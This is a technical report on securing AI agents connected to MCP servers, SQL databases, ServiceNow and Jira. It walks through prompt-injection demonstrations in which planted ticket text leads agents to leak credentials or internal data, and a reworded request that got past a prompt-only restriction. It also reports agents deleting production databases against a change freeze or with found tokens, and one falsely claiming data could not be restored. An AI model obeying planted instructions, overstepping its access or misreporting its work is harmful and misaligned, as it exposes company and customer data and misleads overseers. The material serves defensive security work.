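Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, reported that 88% of open-source MCP servers need credentials, 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, and 8.5% use OAuth. He works for Astrix, which sells credential management. His team collected 5,205 repositories from GitHub, sorting the search results by popularity because GitHub returns only the first 1,000 matches for each query. They then had a language model read each repository's README, but not its code.

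The model could not identify the type of credential for another 26.4% of servers, so the true share for OAuth could in principle be as high as 35%. The sample is also smaller than the headline figure of 5,200 servers. About 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real server, which leaves roughly 3,600. Despite both problems, static keys are probably much more common than OAuth, at least among popular projects in October 2025. Of the servers that use API keys, 79% read them from environment variables, which is less alarming than it looks because MCP prescribes this for local servers.

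In Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen*, the security company Knostic reported 1,862 MCP servers that anyone can reach over the internet. Its researchers applied more than 100 filters to Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and looked for servers that answered an opening message without credentials. They checked 119 by hand, and all of them listed their tools to an anonymous caller. Because the search selected servers that answered, it can't show what share of MCP servers lack authentication. The researchers also never called a tool, so they didn't establish that strangers could use any. *The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, from the security company Wiz, notes that a well-built server can list its tools openly and still refuse unauthorized calls. Wiz tried anonymous calls, and some servers blocked them while others did not. A server that allows them uses its stored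 credentials for whoever connects.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, give a better estimate of the share. They gathered 28,715 candidate addresses from the search engines Shodan and FOFA and confirmed 7,973 as live MCP servers. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without authentication, 29% used static tokens or keys, and 30.45% used OAuth. Most of the open servers they examined were tests or demonstrations, but one was a company's internal customer database that let anyone query more than 5,000 records.

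Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports a much higher figure. Of the 414 servers he tested in July, 91.8% had no OAuth. He drew candidates from eleven sources, including code repositories and MCP directories. His figure includes servers that require a static key. Counted the same way, the figure for Zhou and colleagues is about 70%. The rest of the difference may come from the choice of servers, since open servers are easier to examine than closed ones.

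Even servers that use OAuth can be set up badly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 of them and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. They tested only servers that let clients register automatically, and 96.6% had flaws in that feature, so the result may not hold for OAuth servers without it.

### Work on standards for agent identity

Standards bodies want services to be able to tell when they are dealing with an agent and who sent it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a project on this in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In it, NIST asks how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action and how to link its identity to a person's. NIST also asks how to apply least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions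 it needs, when nobody can fully predict what the agent will need. It received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

NIST drew on them for a post in August about old habits that cause trouble with agents. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese news report, lists among these habits sharing a user's login with an agent, relying on long-lived API keys, and giving an agent all the rights of its user. In October Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, followed with ten principles. As Biometric Update summarises them, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should be unable to alter the record of its actions. NIST acknowledges that current standards don't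 yet meet all ten. It plans a practical guide, but in November its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed the work as open for comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which US agencies now have to use in place of "AI".)

Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and it lapses after six months unless its authors renew it. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed an addition to OAuth for agents that act on behalf of users. The draft expired in February 2026, although WorkOS described what appears to be the same proposal as new in April. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) is more conservative and builds on existing mechanisms, including token exchange to reduce an agent's authority. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover agents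 that delegate to other agents. All three are individual proposals, not standards.

The disagreement is partly about whether agents need new mechanisms at all. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), another draft, treats an agent as an ordinary workload, a running program with its own identifier and credentials, and requires that the user's identity accompany its requests and appear in the audit trail. This seems the more practical course, since companies already run systems that identify workloads, but it has a drawback for users. A log that ties every action to an employee helps investigators, but it also gives the employer a detailed record of what each employee asked for. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for.

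### A delegated token still carries all of its user's rights

Delegation doesn't stop an agent from misusing rights that its user has. Suppose Maria is allowed to delete her 50 customer records, and her agent reads a ticket containing planted instructions to delete them. The service deletes the records because the request carries a valid token from someone with permission. If Maria is an administrator, her token may reach all 10,000 records, and the only remaining advantage over a shared account is that the log identifies her.

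An agent's speed makes this worse. Maria might never use most of her permissions, and if she began deleting the wrong records by hand, she would probably notice after the first few. According to @IT, NIST warns that an agent with the same rights can work across many tools and data sets in a short time and may delete data or code.

An agent with tokens for two services can also combine permissions that are harmless separately. Suppose Maria is allowed to read salary figures in one system and publish pages in another. If a misled agent copies the figures to a public page, each service receives a request that Maria is permitted to make and has no information about the other service. In the concept paper, Booth and colleagues ask how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, but they don't answer the question.

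The objection is right about what delegation can't do, but shared accounts have the same weakness and usually broader access. It is a reason to give the agent fewer rights than its user. Biometric Update reports that NIST's principles combine several measures against a confused deputy, including delegation, least privilege and access decisions made by fixed rules. A company could configure the service to refuse requests to delete customer records from any agent's token, whoever asks. Maria would then have to delete records herself. For summarising tickets, a token that can only read, and only in the ticket system, would prevent both the deletion and the publication of salaries, even if Maria were an administrator.

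## Running SQL queries

A ticket system's API offers a fixed list of operations. Most business databases instead accept SQL (Structured Query Language), and a single SQL statement can read, change or delete any number of rows. A tool that runs any SQL statement a model writes lets the model do anything the tool's database account is permitted to do. The choice of account therefore matters even more than it does for tickets.

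### From a question to rows

A relational database stores data in tables with named columns, and its schema lists the tables, the columns and the links between them. For example, a wholesaler has 50 customers and an `orders` table with one row per order. An employee of one customer asks the wholesaler's agent, "How many of our orders haven't shipped?"

1. The agent reads the schema. The harness may include it in the model's input from the start, or the model may call a tool that returns it. Without the schema, the model would have to guess whether the column it needs is `status`, `state` or `shipped_at`.

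2. The model writes a query and generates a tool call with the query as its argument.

3. The executor sends the query over a database connection. It opened this connection earlier with the account's credential and usually keeps it open for many queries. The database applies that account's permissions to everything that arrives over the connection.

4. The database parses the query, checks that the account may read the tables and columns in it, and runs it. The executor gets back either rows or an error.

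5. The harness adds the rows or the error to the model's input, and the model writes an answer or tries another query.

The query and its result might look like this:

```sql
SELECT status, count(*) AS number
FROM orders
GROUP BY status;
```

```
 status  | number
---------+--------
 open    |     12
 shipped |    188
```

The model then generates "12 of your orders haven't shipped." Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part IV*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, divides the process slightly differently, into classifying the question, writing the SQL, executing it and summarising the result.

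If the model writes `state` for a column named `status`, the database returns an error that names the missing column, and the agent can correct the query. A valid query that answers a slightly different question is more dangerous. The wholesaler might mark a partly shipped order as "shipped", and the count of 12 would then be too low. The database can't detect this, so it returns the number without a warning.

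Statements that change data return even less. After an `UPDATE`, PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, reports only how many rows changed. The executor can run the statement inside a transaction, a group of statements that take effect together or not at all, and check that number before committing. If the agent meant to change one order and the database reports 200, the executor can roll the transaction back. After a commit, the company needs a backup or another record of the old values to restore them.

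### How often the query is right

Researchers call this task text-to-SQL and usually measure it by execution accuracy. Each test question comes with a reference query, and the model's query counts as correct if it returns the same result. *EntSQL* (2026), a test built from a company's real operational data, uses this measure. Over N questions, the score is

EX = (1/N) Σ 1[R(Ŷᵢ) = R(Yᵢ)],

where Yᵢ is the reference query for question i, Ŷᵢ is the model's query, R gives the result of running a query on the test database, and 1[…] equals 1 if the two results match and 0 if they don't.

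Comparing query results is fairer than comparing query text, because many different queries give the same answer. In an early trial for *ESQ-Bench* (2026), a test on Oracle databases, GPT-4o-mini reproduced the text of the reference query for 2 of 46 questions but got the right result for 28 of 45. However, a wrong query can return the right result by luck. If the test data contains no cancelled orders, a query that counts cancelled orders as open will pass the test but give wrong results in production.

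Scores fall sharply as the databases become more realistic. *Agentic Jackal* (2026) cites execution accuracy of over 90% on Spider, an academic test from 2018. It cites about 73% on BIRD, which has larger databases, and roughly 21% in early results on Spider 2.0. According to XLANG Lab, the group behind Spider 2.0, the test's tasks involve several SQL dialects and databases with more than 3,000 columns. When the lab launched the test in 2024, GPT-4o solved 10.1% of the tasks, compared with 86.6% on the original Spider.

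Models have improved since then, though the recent figures are weak evidence. Interfaze's *Spider-2.0-Lite*, a leaderboard for one part of the test, lists Claude Sonnet 5 at 50.6% and Gemini 3.5 Flash at 46.7%. Interfaze sells a competing system and puts it first, at 52.9%. The questions are deliberately hard and the answer keys contain many mistakes, so even if these scores are accurate, they don't mean that half of all queries in 2026 are wrong.

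Jin, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 52.8% of the examples they audited from BIRD and 62.8% of those from Spider 2.0-Snow, another part of Spider 2.0. The BIRD audit covered a selection of 498 questions. Spider 2.0-Snow has 547 questions, but its makers have published reference queries for only 121. Errors in a benchmark can cause a model's correct answers to be marked wrong, or its wrong answers to be marked correct. When the researchers corrected the BIRD examples, agents' scores changed by between −7% and +31%, and some agents moved by as many as nine places in the ranking.

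Scores also depend heavily on which questions are asked and how they are worded. On the full 550 questions of *ESQ-Bench*, GPT-4o scored 79.8%, 60.3% and 57.2% on the three tiers, but on an earlier slice of 142 questions it scored 95.8% on the third tier. *Agentic Jackal* reports that models translated over 90% of literally worded requests into Jira's query language, but fewer than 30% of some paraphrased versions. A company's employees are more likely to paraphrase, and they use terms such as "active customer" that may be defined only in an internal document. *EntSQL* therefore gives the model such a document along with the schema.

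A company can't determine its own error rate from any of these leaderboards. It would learn more by testing on a hundred questions its staff have asked, with answers someone has checked.

### Why parameterised queries do not help

In SQL injection, an attacker enters a piece of SQL where an application expects a value, such as a name. If the application pastes the entry into a statement, the database runs the attacker's SQL along with the developer's. The standard defence is a parameterised query, in which the developer writes the statement with placeholders and the application sends the values separately:

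```sql
SELECT id, status, total
FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = $1 AND status = $2;
```

The database determines the structure of the statement without using the values, so it only compares whatever someone enters for `$2` with the `status` column. The worst result is usually an empty list.

Parameterised queries protect against SQL injection only if a developer has written the structure of the statement. When the model writes the whole statement, it chooses the tables, columns and conditions as well as the values, so the executor has no trusted template to keep separate from untrusted input. A planted instruction can then lead the model to write a valid statement that reads the wrong table. This attack needs no stray quotation marks or semicolons, and placeholders in the statement would not prevent it.

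A tool with a fixed query restores the defence. The wholesaler could offer a tool, `list_orders`, that contains the query above. The model fills in only the status, and the executor takes the customer's number from the login. Planted text could then make the agent list the wrong orders for that customer, but not another customer's orders. Like any narrow tool, `list_orders` can't answer questions its developer didn't foresee, such as which month had the most late deliveries.

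Free-form SQL suits an analyst who already has permission to read every table, since the agent exposes little that the analyst couldn't already see. An agent that serves customers is safer with fixed queries, unless the database itself keeps each customer's data separate.

Some developers write access rules into the model's instructions. Park built a test agent whose instructions prohibited queries on restricted tables. It refused a direct request for employee records but wrote the query when Park reworded the request. The prohibition existed only in the prompt, so nothing prevented the database from running the query.

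### What the database can enforce

A database checks permissions on every statement, including those a model writes. Administrators assign permissions to roles, which are accounts or groups of accounts. They can combine several kinds of limit:

| Limit | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only role | Direct changes to tables | Reading everything the role may read |
| View, a stored query that users treat as a table | Reading columns or rows that the view omits | Reading everything the view includes |
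| Row-level security | Access to rows that belong to others | Misuse of the user's own rows |
| Time limit | Slow queries that hold up other users | Harmful queries that finish quickly |
| Row limit | Copying a large table with one query | Copying it with many queries |
| Read replica, a copy that accepts no changes | Changes, and extra load on the main database | Reading all the copied data |

Row-level security attaches a condition to a table, and the database applies it to every query on that table. In PostgreSQL, the wholesaler could give each customer a role, record that role's name in each order, and set this policy:

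```sql
ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
  USING (customer_role = current_user);

GRANT SELECT ON orders TO customer_07;
```

If the table has 10,000 rows divided equally among the 50 customers, each customer owns 200. An agent that connects as `customer_07` and asks for every order gets those 200 rows, but the same query from an administrator's account returns all 10,000, because PostgreSQL exempts administrators from these policies. It also exempts the table's owner by default, so a developer who tests one from the owner's account may conclude that the policy doesn't work.

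The policy also affects totals. The earlier query returned 12 open and 188 shipped orders because it ran in the customer's role. In the administrator's account, it might return 640 open and 9,360 shipped, and the model would tell the customer that 640 orders hadn't shipped. Conversely, a manager who uses an agent with a customer's role to ask how many orders the company has will get the wrong answer, 200. PostgreSQL doesn't indicate when it has left rows out, so the harness should tell the model which rows the account can see.

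Separate database logins become awkward when there are thousands of customers, so many applications share one login and store the current customer's number in a connection setting, which the policy reads. This is safe as long as developers write all the SQL, but not if a model can write a statement that changes the setting. PostgreSQL also lets an ordinary session change its own time limit and switch off its read-only default. But no statement can give a role a permission that the administrator has withheld. A developer who lets a model write SQL should therefore rely on the role's permissions and enforce time limits in the executor, which can cancel a query from outside the session.

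An account with read-only access may still be able to change data, because a `SELECT` can call a function, and some functions change data using their owner's permissions. The administrator has to restrict those functions separately. By default, a PostgreSQL view also reads its tables with its owner's permissions, so a view that an administrator created can expose rows that row-level security would otherwise hide.

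Row limits are easy to set too high. Prisma, a company that makes software for connecting applications to databases, lets developers limit both rows and time. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026), who leads Prisma's engineering team, gives an example limit of 10,000 rows and one second. That may stop a runaway query, but it would still let a query return the wholesaler's entire order table. A low limit creates a different problem, because a model that receives the first 100 rows may treat them as the whole result unless the executor reports that it left rows out.

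### The Supabase demonstration of July 2025

In July 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated an attack on an agent that reads customers' messages using an administrator's account (summarised in Willison, 2025, *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*). In the demonstration, a developer keeps an application's data in Supabase and uses Cursor, a code editor whose built-in agent connects to the database through Supabase's MCP server. The attacker, a customer, files a support ticket containing instructions for the agent.

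When the developer asks for the latest tickets, the agent queries the messages table and receives the planted instructions among the rows. It then reads `integration_tokens`, a private table of credentials, and inserts the contents into the ticket as a new message. The customer opens the ticket and reads the credentials. The database allows the agent's statements because the agent connects as `service_role`, an account exempt from row-level security. The agent is a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its privileges.

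The attack was a demonstration and involved no real customer. Supabase replied that September in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), saying that no customer had reported a leak through MCP. It also denied that MCP bypasses row-level security, which it described as fully enforced, but acknowledged that the agent in this case ran with higher privileges. The two companies largely agree on the mechanism. The policies worked, but the agent used an account they didn't cover. If the agent's role had lacked access to `integration_tokens`, the second query would have returned a permission error.

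Supabase's server has a read-only mode and settings that restrict it to a single project or turn off groups of tools. Its documentation already recommended the first two when General Analysis published its findings, as Willison acknowledges. Read-only mode would have blocked the insertion that delivered the credentials to the customer. But the agent could still have read them, and could have passed them on through a tool for sending email or fetching web pages if it had one. Supabase accepts that prompt injection remains the main concern even in read-only mode.

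The company also wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands inside them, tested the warnings on weaker models, and experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It reported that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Its main advice is to connect agents only to development databases or anonymised data, never to production data, the live data that customers depend on. Following this advice would have prevented the leak, but it rules out an agent that answers questions about real tickets.

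The plans that Supabase announced in the same post are more relevant to such uses. They include access tokens with narrower permissions and an MCP server built on PostgREST, a program that turns web requests into database queries. The server would use the customer's existing permissions and row-level policies, and the model would not have to write SQL.

### Why checking the text of a query is weaker

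Many MCP servers for databases inspect a query before they run it. In 2026, the security company Akamai published a review of about 300 official MCP servers, conducted with an automated AI tool. It described flaws in three of them, and the first two involve these query checks.

Apache Doris is a database for analysing large amounts of data. Its MCP server authenticated users, gave each a clearance level and validated every query. However, it also accepted a database name, which it placed in front of the query without checking. A caller could therefore put SQL in the name. The validator examined only the first part of the combined text, so the server ran statements that it should have rejected. The server needed to compare the name with a list of permitted ones. Ordinary parameters would not have fixed this, because they carry values, not table or database names. Apache released a patch in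 December 2025.

StarTree's MCP server for Apache Pinot, another analytical database, accepted calls without authentication from anyone who could reach it when a developer turned on access over HTTP. It checked only whether a query began with `SELECT`, so a stranger could read any table. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0. Akamai warns of a full takeover of the database, but the queries it describes only read data. StarTree added authentication in October 2025, two weeks after Akamai contacted it, but left the weak query check in the code.

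The third server, for Alibaba's managed database service RDS, had a search tool that required no authentication either. It returned table names and descriptions of their structure, which can help an attacker plan further queries. Alibaba classed the report as "not applicable" and decided not to fix the flaw. Akamai calls the three servers representative of a broader problem but doesn't report how many of the 300 had similar flaws.

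The Doris and Pinot cases illustrate why inspecting a query's text is weaker than limiting the account that runs it. A reliable inspector must interpret SQL exactly as the database does, including comments, nested queries and function calls. Doris's validator failed at this because it stopped too early. Even an inspector that parsed every query correctly would need the rules for which rows each user may see, and the database can apply those rules itself. If the wholesaler's server had the same flaw as the Doris server but connected as `customer_07`, an attacker could read only that customer's 200 orders.

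Inspection is still useful against honest mistakes. Prisma's software can reject a `DELETE` without a `WHERE` clause, the condition that selects which rows to delete. A statement without one empties the table, and Madden describes it as the classic way for an agent to wipe data. Permissions can't prevent this error when the account needs to delete single rows. But an agent can still empty the table by accident if it writes a condition that happens to be true of every row, because that statement passes the check.

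### Deletions without an attacker

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service whose agent builds and runs software, when the agent deleted a live database. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the freeze was evidently an instruction to the agent rather than a limit on what its account could do. The agent also told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he later restored it himself. It gave "panic" as one reason for its actions, but that explanation is generated text, like the false claim about recovery, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

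Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion. In a post that NDTV reproduced, he wrote that it was "Unacceptable and should never be possible" and said Replit would automatically separate development and production databases. The company also promised a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. By October, Replit kept deleted databases for seven days, during which its support staff could restore them (Replit, 2025).

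PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, lost its production database and backups in April 2026. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, an agent in Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted them with a single call while working on something unrelated, and rental firms could not find the bookings of customers who had come to collect their cars. Railway, the cloud provider that hosted the database, confirmed the incident.

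An agent deleted PocketOS's database through an API call that contained no SQL. According to Railway's account of the incident, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent found an API token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. The token gave access to the whole Railway account, although Railway also offers tokens for a single project. Railway's website delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but this part of its API carried them out immediately. The backups then appeared to be gone too, but Railway recovered the data, as PocketOS's founder confirmed in a message quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). The API now has the same 48-hour delay.

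In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the engineer Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata) describes an earlier deletion, on 26 February 2026, by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He had let the agent run Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a file that records what already exists. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform created duplicates of resources he already had. He asked the agent to remove the duplicates and gave it an archive from the old computer for comparison. The agent replaced the new file with the old one and told Terraform to destroy everything listed in it, including the live database of a course platform.

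The deleted database held two and a half years of students' work, including one table with more than 1.9 million rows. Its automatic snapshots were also deleted. Amazon, which hosted the platform, found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it about 24 hours later. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake started the problem, but by Grigorev's account he also ignored the agent's advice to keep two projects separate and didn't review the destructive command before letting the agent run it.

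A third case from 2026 rests only on a developer's post on Reddit. In the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, Antipov (2026) writes that Claude Opus 5 emptied all 22 tables of a personal project in July. The agent was using an older version of Prisma, which needed a temporary "shadow" database that it wiped at the start of each run. The agent gave Prisma the address of the production database as the shadow database. Madden describes what seems to be the same incident and confirms that Prisma works this way, but not that the incident happened. The new version of Prisma does not use a shadow database.

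A read-only database role would have prevented the last of these deletions, provided the agent had no other credential. It would not have saved PocketOS's or Grigorev's data, because those agents deleted the database from outside, through the cloud provider. An agent that can run commands may use any credential it finds on the machine, and Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program that has the credentials for a production database. Those credentials and the backups therefore have to be kept where the agent can't reach them. alexeyondata reports keeping copies outside Terraform's control since the incident and restoring one into a new database every night to check that it works.

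## Creating and updating tickets in ServiceNow and Jira

An agent can do far less through a ticket system's API than with a SQL database, but companies attach other processes to their tickets, so changing one word in a record can order a laptop or give a contractor access to payroll data. How easily an agent can trigger such a process depends partly on the ticket system. ServiceNow, whose software runs the help desks of many large companies, stores a ticket as a row in a table and lets programs edit its status like any other field. Jira has a separate operation for moving a ticket from one status to another.

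### Updating an incident in ServiceNow

ServiceNow calls a report of a fault an incident. ServiceNow's *Table API* gives programs the same operations for incidents as for every other table: read, create, update and delete. The address contains the name of the table and the record's identifier, or `sys_id`. This request, adapted from ServiceNow's own example, assigns an incident to someone, raises its urgency and adds a comment:

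```
PATCH /api/now/table/incident/ef43c6d40a0a0b5700c77f9bf387afe3 HTTP/1.1
Host: instance.servicenow.com
Authorization: Bearer ABC123
Accept: application/json
Content-Type: application/json

{"assigned_to": "681b365ec0a80164000fb0b05854a0cd",
 "urgency": "1",
 "comments": "Elevating urgency, this is a blocking issue"}
```

When an agent updates a ticket, ServiceNow checks that the calling account has a role that allows the change, updates the record and returns it with code 200. In ServiceNow's sample response, the urgency and the assignee match the request, but the `comments` field is empty because ServiceNow stores comments as separate entries. An agent that compares the response with what it sent may conclude that the comment was lost and post it again.

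To create an incident, a program sends a POST request to the table's address without a `sys_id`. In ServiceNow's example, the request sets the urgency and impact to 2, and ServiceNow calculates a priority of 3 from those two fields. An agent that edits the urgency or impact may therefore also change the priority, which many companies use to set response deadlines.

Searching for incidents before changing them carries a less obvious risk. If part of a query is invalid, such as a misspelled field name, ServiceNow by default ignores that part and returns the records that match the rest, whereas a SQL database would return an error. Suppose a company has 4,000 open incidents, 12 of them about its VPN. An agent that asks for open incidents in the VPN category but misspells `category` gets all 4,000. If it then closes every incident in the result, it closes 3,988 by mistake.

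An administrator can make ServiceNow return no rows for an invalid query, but that setting applies to every list and script in the company's ServiceNow system, some of which may rely on the old behaviour. A harness could instead check field names against the table's definition, or stop a loop before it changes more records than the user expected.

ServiceNow applies a query's row limit before it checks access. If an agent asks for the first 100 incidents and its account isn't allowed to read any of them, it gets an empty list, even if it could read the next 100. The model may then wrongly tell the user that there are no incidents.

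### Moving an issue through a Jira workflow

A workflow is a set of statuses and the permitted moves between them, which Jira calls transitions. A company might allow a ticket to go from "Open" to "In review" and then to "Closed", but not directly from "Open" to "Closed". It can also require certain fields or limit who may make a move.

An ordinary edit can't change a Jira ticket's status. Atlassian's *Issues* warns that the edit operation ignores transitions, although its request format has a field for one. An agent that puts a transition in an edit may see its other changes succeed and wrongly report that the ticket is closed. Closing OPS-42 properly takes two requests:

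1. The executor sends a GET request to `/rest/api/3/issue/OPS-42/transitions`. Jira returns the transitions that this user may perform from the ticket's current status, each with an identifier, a name and the status it leads to.

2. The model, or code written for the purpose, picks a transition from the list, and the executor posts its identifier to the same address:

```
POST /rest/api/3/issue/OPS-42/transitions HTTP/1.1
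Host: your-domain.atlassian.net
Authorization: Bearer ABC123
Content-Type: application/json

{"transition": {"id": "5"},
 "fields": {"resolution": {"name": "Fixed"}}}
```

The name of a Jira transition doesn't reliably indicate which status it leads to. In Atlassian's sample response, "Close Issue" leads to "In Progress", and "QA Review" leads to "Closed". This is presumably placeholder data, but administrators choose both names, so a real workflow could contain the same mismatch. A tool for closing tickets should therefore select the transition by its resulting status. An empty list of transitions is ambiguous, because Jira returns one both when the workflow allows no further move and when the user lacks permission to make any.

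In ServiceNow, a program changes an incident's status by writing to its `state` field, in which 7 stands for "closed". Any further rules come from scripts that run when a record changes. This makes status changes harder to supervise than in Jira, where a gateway can allow edits and block transitions because they go to different addresses. In ServiceNow, correcting a typing error and closing an incident are both PATCH requests to the same address, so a gateway has to read the request body to tell them apart.

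Jira's token scopes don't separate editing tickets from transitioning them either. The scope Atlassian recommends, `write:jira-work`, covers editing, transitioning and deleting tickets, as well as emailing people about them. Atlassian's narrower scopes separate deletion and email, but editing and transitioning both require `write:issue:jira`. An administrator who wants an agent to edit tickets without closing them can use Jira's project permissions, which treat transitions as a separate right.

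### What one update can set off

The response to an update describes the ticket and usually nothing else. Other people and programs may react to the change as well:

| Reaction | How an update causes it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The service emails the people who follow the ticket | A customer receives a guess that the agent meant for colleagues |
| Approval | A new status asks a manager for a decision or records one | A purchase goes ahead without the manager's decision |
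| Access grant | A program adds someone to a group once a request is approved | The wrong person can open confidential files |
| Script | The service runs code that a developer attached to the change | The code alters other tickets or calls another company's API |

Some of these reactions depend on fields that look harmless. ServiceNow's sample incident includes `approval`, with the value "not requested", and `upon_approval`, with the value "proceed", in the same record as the description. Whether an account may write to these fields depends on its roles and the company's scripts. An agent whose account has broad write access to request tables might record an approval that nobody gave. ServiceNow also stores users' roles as records in a table, so an account that may add records there can make someone an administrator.

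#### From an approved ticket to a change in another system

Suppose a company handles access requests in Jira. Ticket ACC-7 is a request for a contractor to see payroll reports. Maria, one of the people allowed to approve such tickets, asks her agent to approve ACC-6, but the model writes ACC-7 instead.

First, the executor posts the "Approve" transition with Maria's token. Jira finds that Maria has permission, changes the status and reports success.

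Jira then notifies a second program, which the company wrote to grant access. That program has registered a webhook, a request that Jira sends to a given address whenever a certain event occurs. According to Scalekit, which sells login software for agents, apps can register Jira webhooks with a filter, and the registration lapses after 30 days unless the app extends it. In this example the filter selects approved access requests. Shortened, the message looks like this:

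```json
{"webhookEvent": "jira:issue_updated",
 "issue": {"key": "ACC-7"},
 "changelog": {"items": [
   {"field": "status",
    "fromString": "Waiting for approval",
    "toString": "Approved"}]}}
```

The access program reads the contractor's name from the ticket and sends a request to the company's identity service, which manages accounts and groups. It uses its own credential:

```
POST /groups/payroll-readers/members HTTP/1.1
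Host: identity.example.com
Authorization: Bearer XYZ789
Content-Type: application/json

{"user": "contractor-31"}
```

The contractor can now open the payroll reports. Maria's agent had no credential for the identity service or the payroll system, and a review of its permissions would have shown only that it could move Jira tickets. The identity service's log lists the access program. To trace the change to Maria's agent, an investigator would have to connect that log entry to ACC-7 and then check the ticket's history, where Jira lists Maria as the author.

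Moving ACC-7 back to "Waiting for approval" wouldn't remove the contractor's access, because the ticket would no longer match the filter and Jira wouldn't notify the access program. Someone would have to remove the contractor from the group separately. If the webhook registration has lapsed, a ticket can also be marked "Approved" although nobody has received access. In both cases, an agent that checks its work by reading the ticket would be wrong about who has access.

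A company that connects an agent to its ticket system therefore needs a list of the programs that react to its tickets. It could block the agent from making the transitions that trigger those programs, such as "Approve", and let it handle comments and labels.

### Built-in agents and official MCP servers

ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, matches a user's message to a fixed procedure, such as resetting a password. Its newer Now Assist agents use a language model to plan a task and choose tools. AppOmni, a company that sells security monitoring for business software, reports that Now Assist agents run with the rights of the user who started the conversation unless an administrator has configured them otherwise. Administrators can make a tool supervised, so that it waits for the user's confirmation, or autonomous. ServiceNow also offers an MCP server for outside agents. An outside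 agent that uses the Table API gets the access that the calling account's roles allow.

Atlassian uses the name Rovo for both the built-in agents it sells and the MCP server it launched in May 2025. An outside agent can use the server to search, create, edit and comment on Jira tickets and to move them through their workflows. Atlassian says the server "never grants access beyond what the user already has".

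How much protection this gives depends on who "the user" is. People normally connect through OAuth and consent in a browser, so the agent has the same permissions they do. If an administrator allows it, a program can instead connect with a personal API token or a service account's key, according to Atlassian's setup instructions. With a service account's key, the agent can do whatever that account is allowed to do.

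Atlassian's *Authentication and authorization* recommends API tokens only for programs that run without a user, but notes that some groups of tools work only with an API token, including those for Jira Service Management, Atlassian's product for support desks. A company that wants its employees to use these tools has to enable API tokens despite that recommendation. According to Atlassian's *Govern external AI access with the Rovo MCP server*, token connections can also come from any web domain, even one the administrator hasn't approved. If the company keeps a list of approved network addresses, they must still come from one of those.

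Administrators can also control what the server can do for all users, by separately allowing or blocking reading, writing and searching in each Atlassian product. Blocking writes suits an agent that only summarises tickets.

### Why tickets are a risky input

A company's own staff write most of the records in its systems, but its support desk accepts text from outsiders. Customers, and often anyone with an email address, can write anything in a ticket, including instructions for an agent working on behalf of an employee who can read far more of the company's data than they can.

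In *PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger (2025) demonstrated this with a proof-of-concept (PoC) attack on Jira Service Management. All three work for Cato Networks, which sells network security. In the demonstration, an outsider uses a company's support portal to file a ticket containing instructions. A support engineer processes the ticket with Claude Sonnet, which is connected to Jira through Atlassian's MCP server. The agent collects internal data that the engineer is allowed to see and writes it into the ticket, where the outsider can read it.

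The outsider never connects to the MCP server. The attack resembles the Supabase demonstration, but the agent there used an account exempt from the database's access rules. Here the engineer's ordinary permissions were enough, so replacing a shared account with delegated tokens would not have prevented the leak. Cato's description of what the outsider gains, "privileged access", is more accurate than the "full access" reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* (2025), because the engineer's permissions still limit what the outsider can reach.

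Waizel and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attack that installs malware rather than extracting data through the ticket. An attacker takes over the email account of a business partner and files a request with planted instructions. When a product manager uses an agent to answer the request, the agent adds a comment to every open ticket with a link to a fake documentation page. A tester follows the link the next day, and the page installs malware. Employees have good reason to trust the comment because it appears in their own ticket system under a colleague's name.

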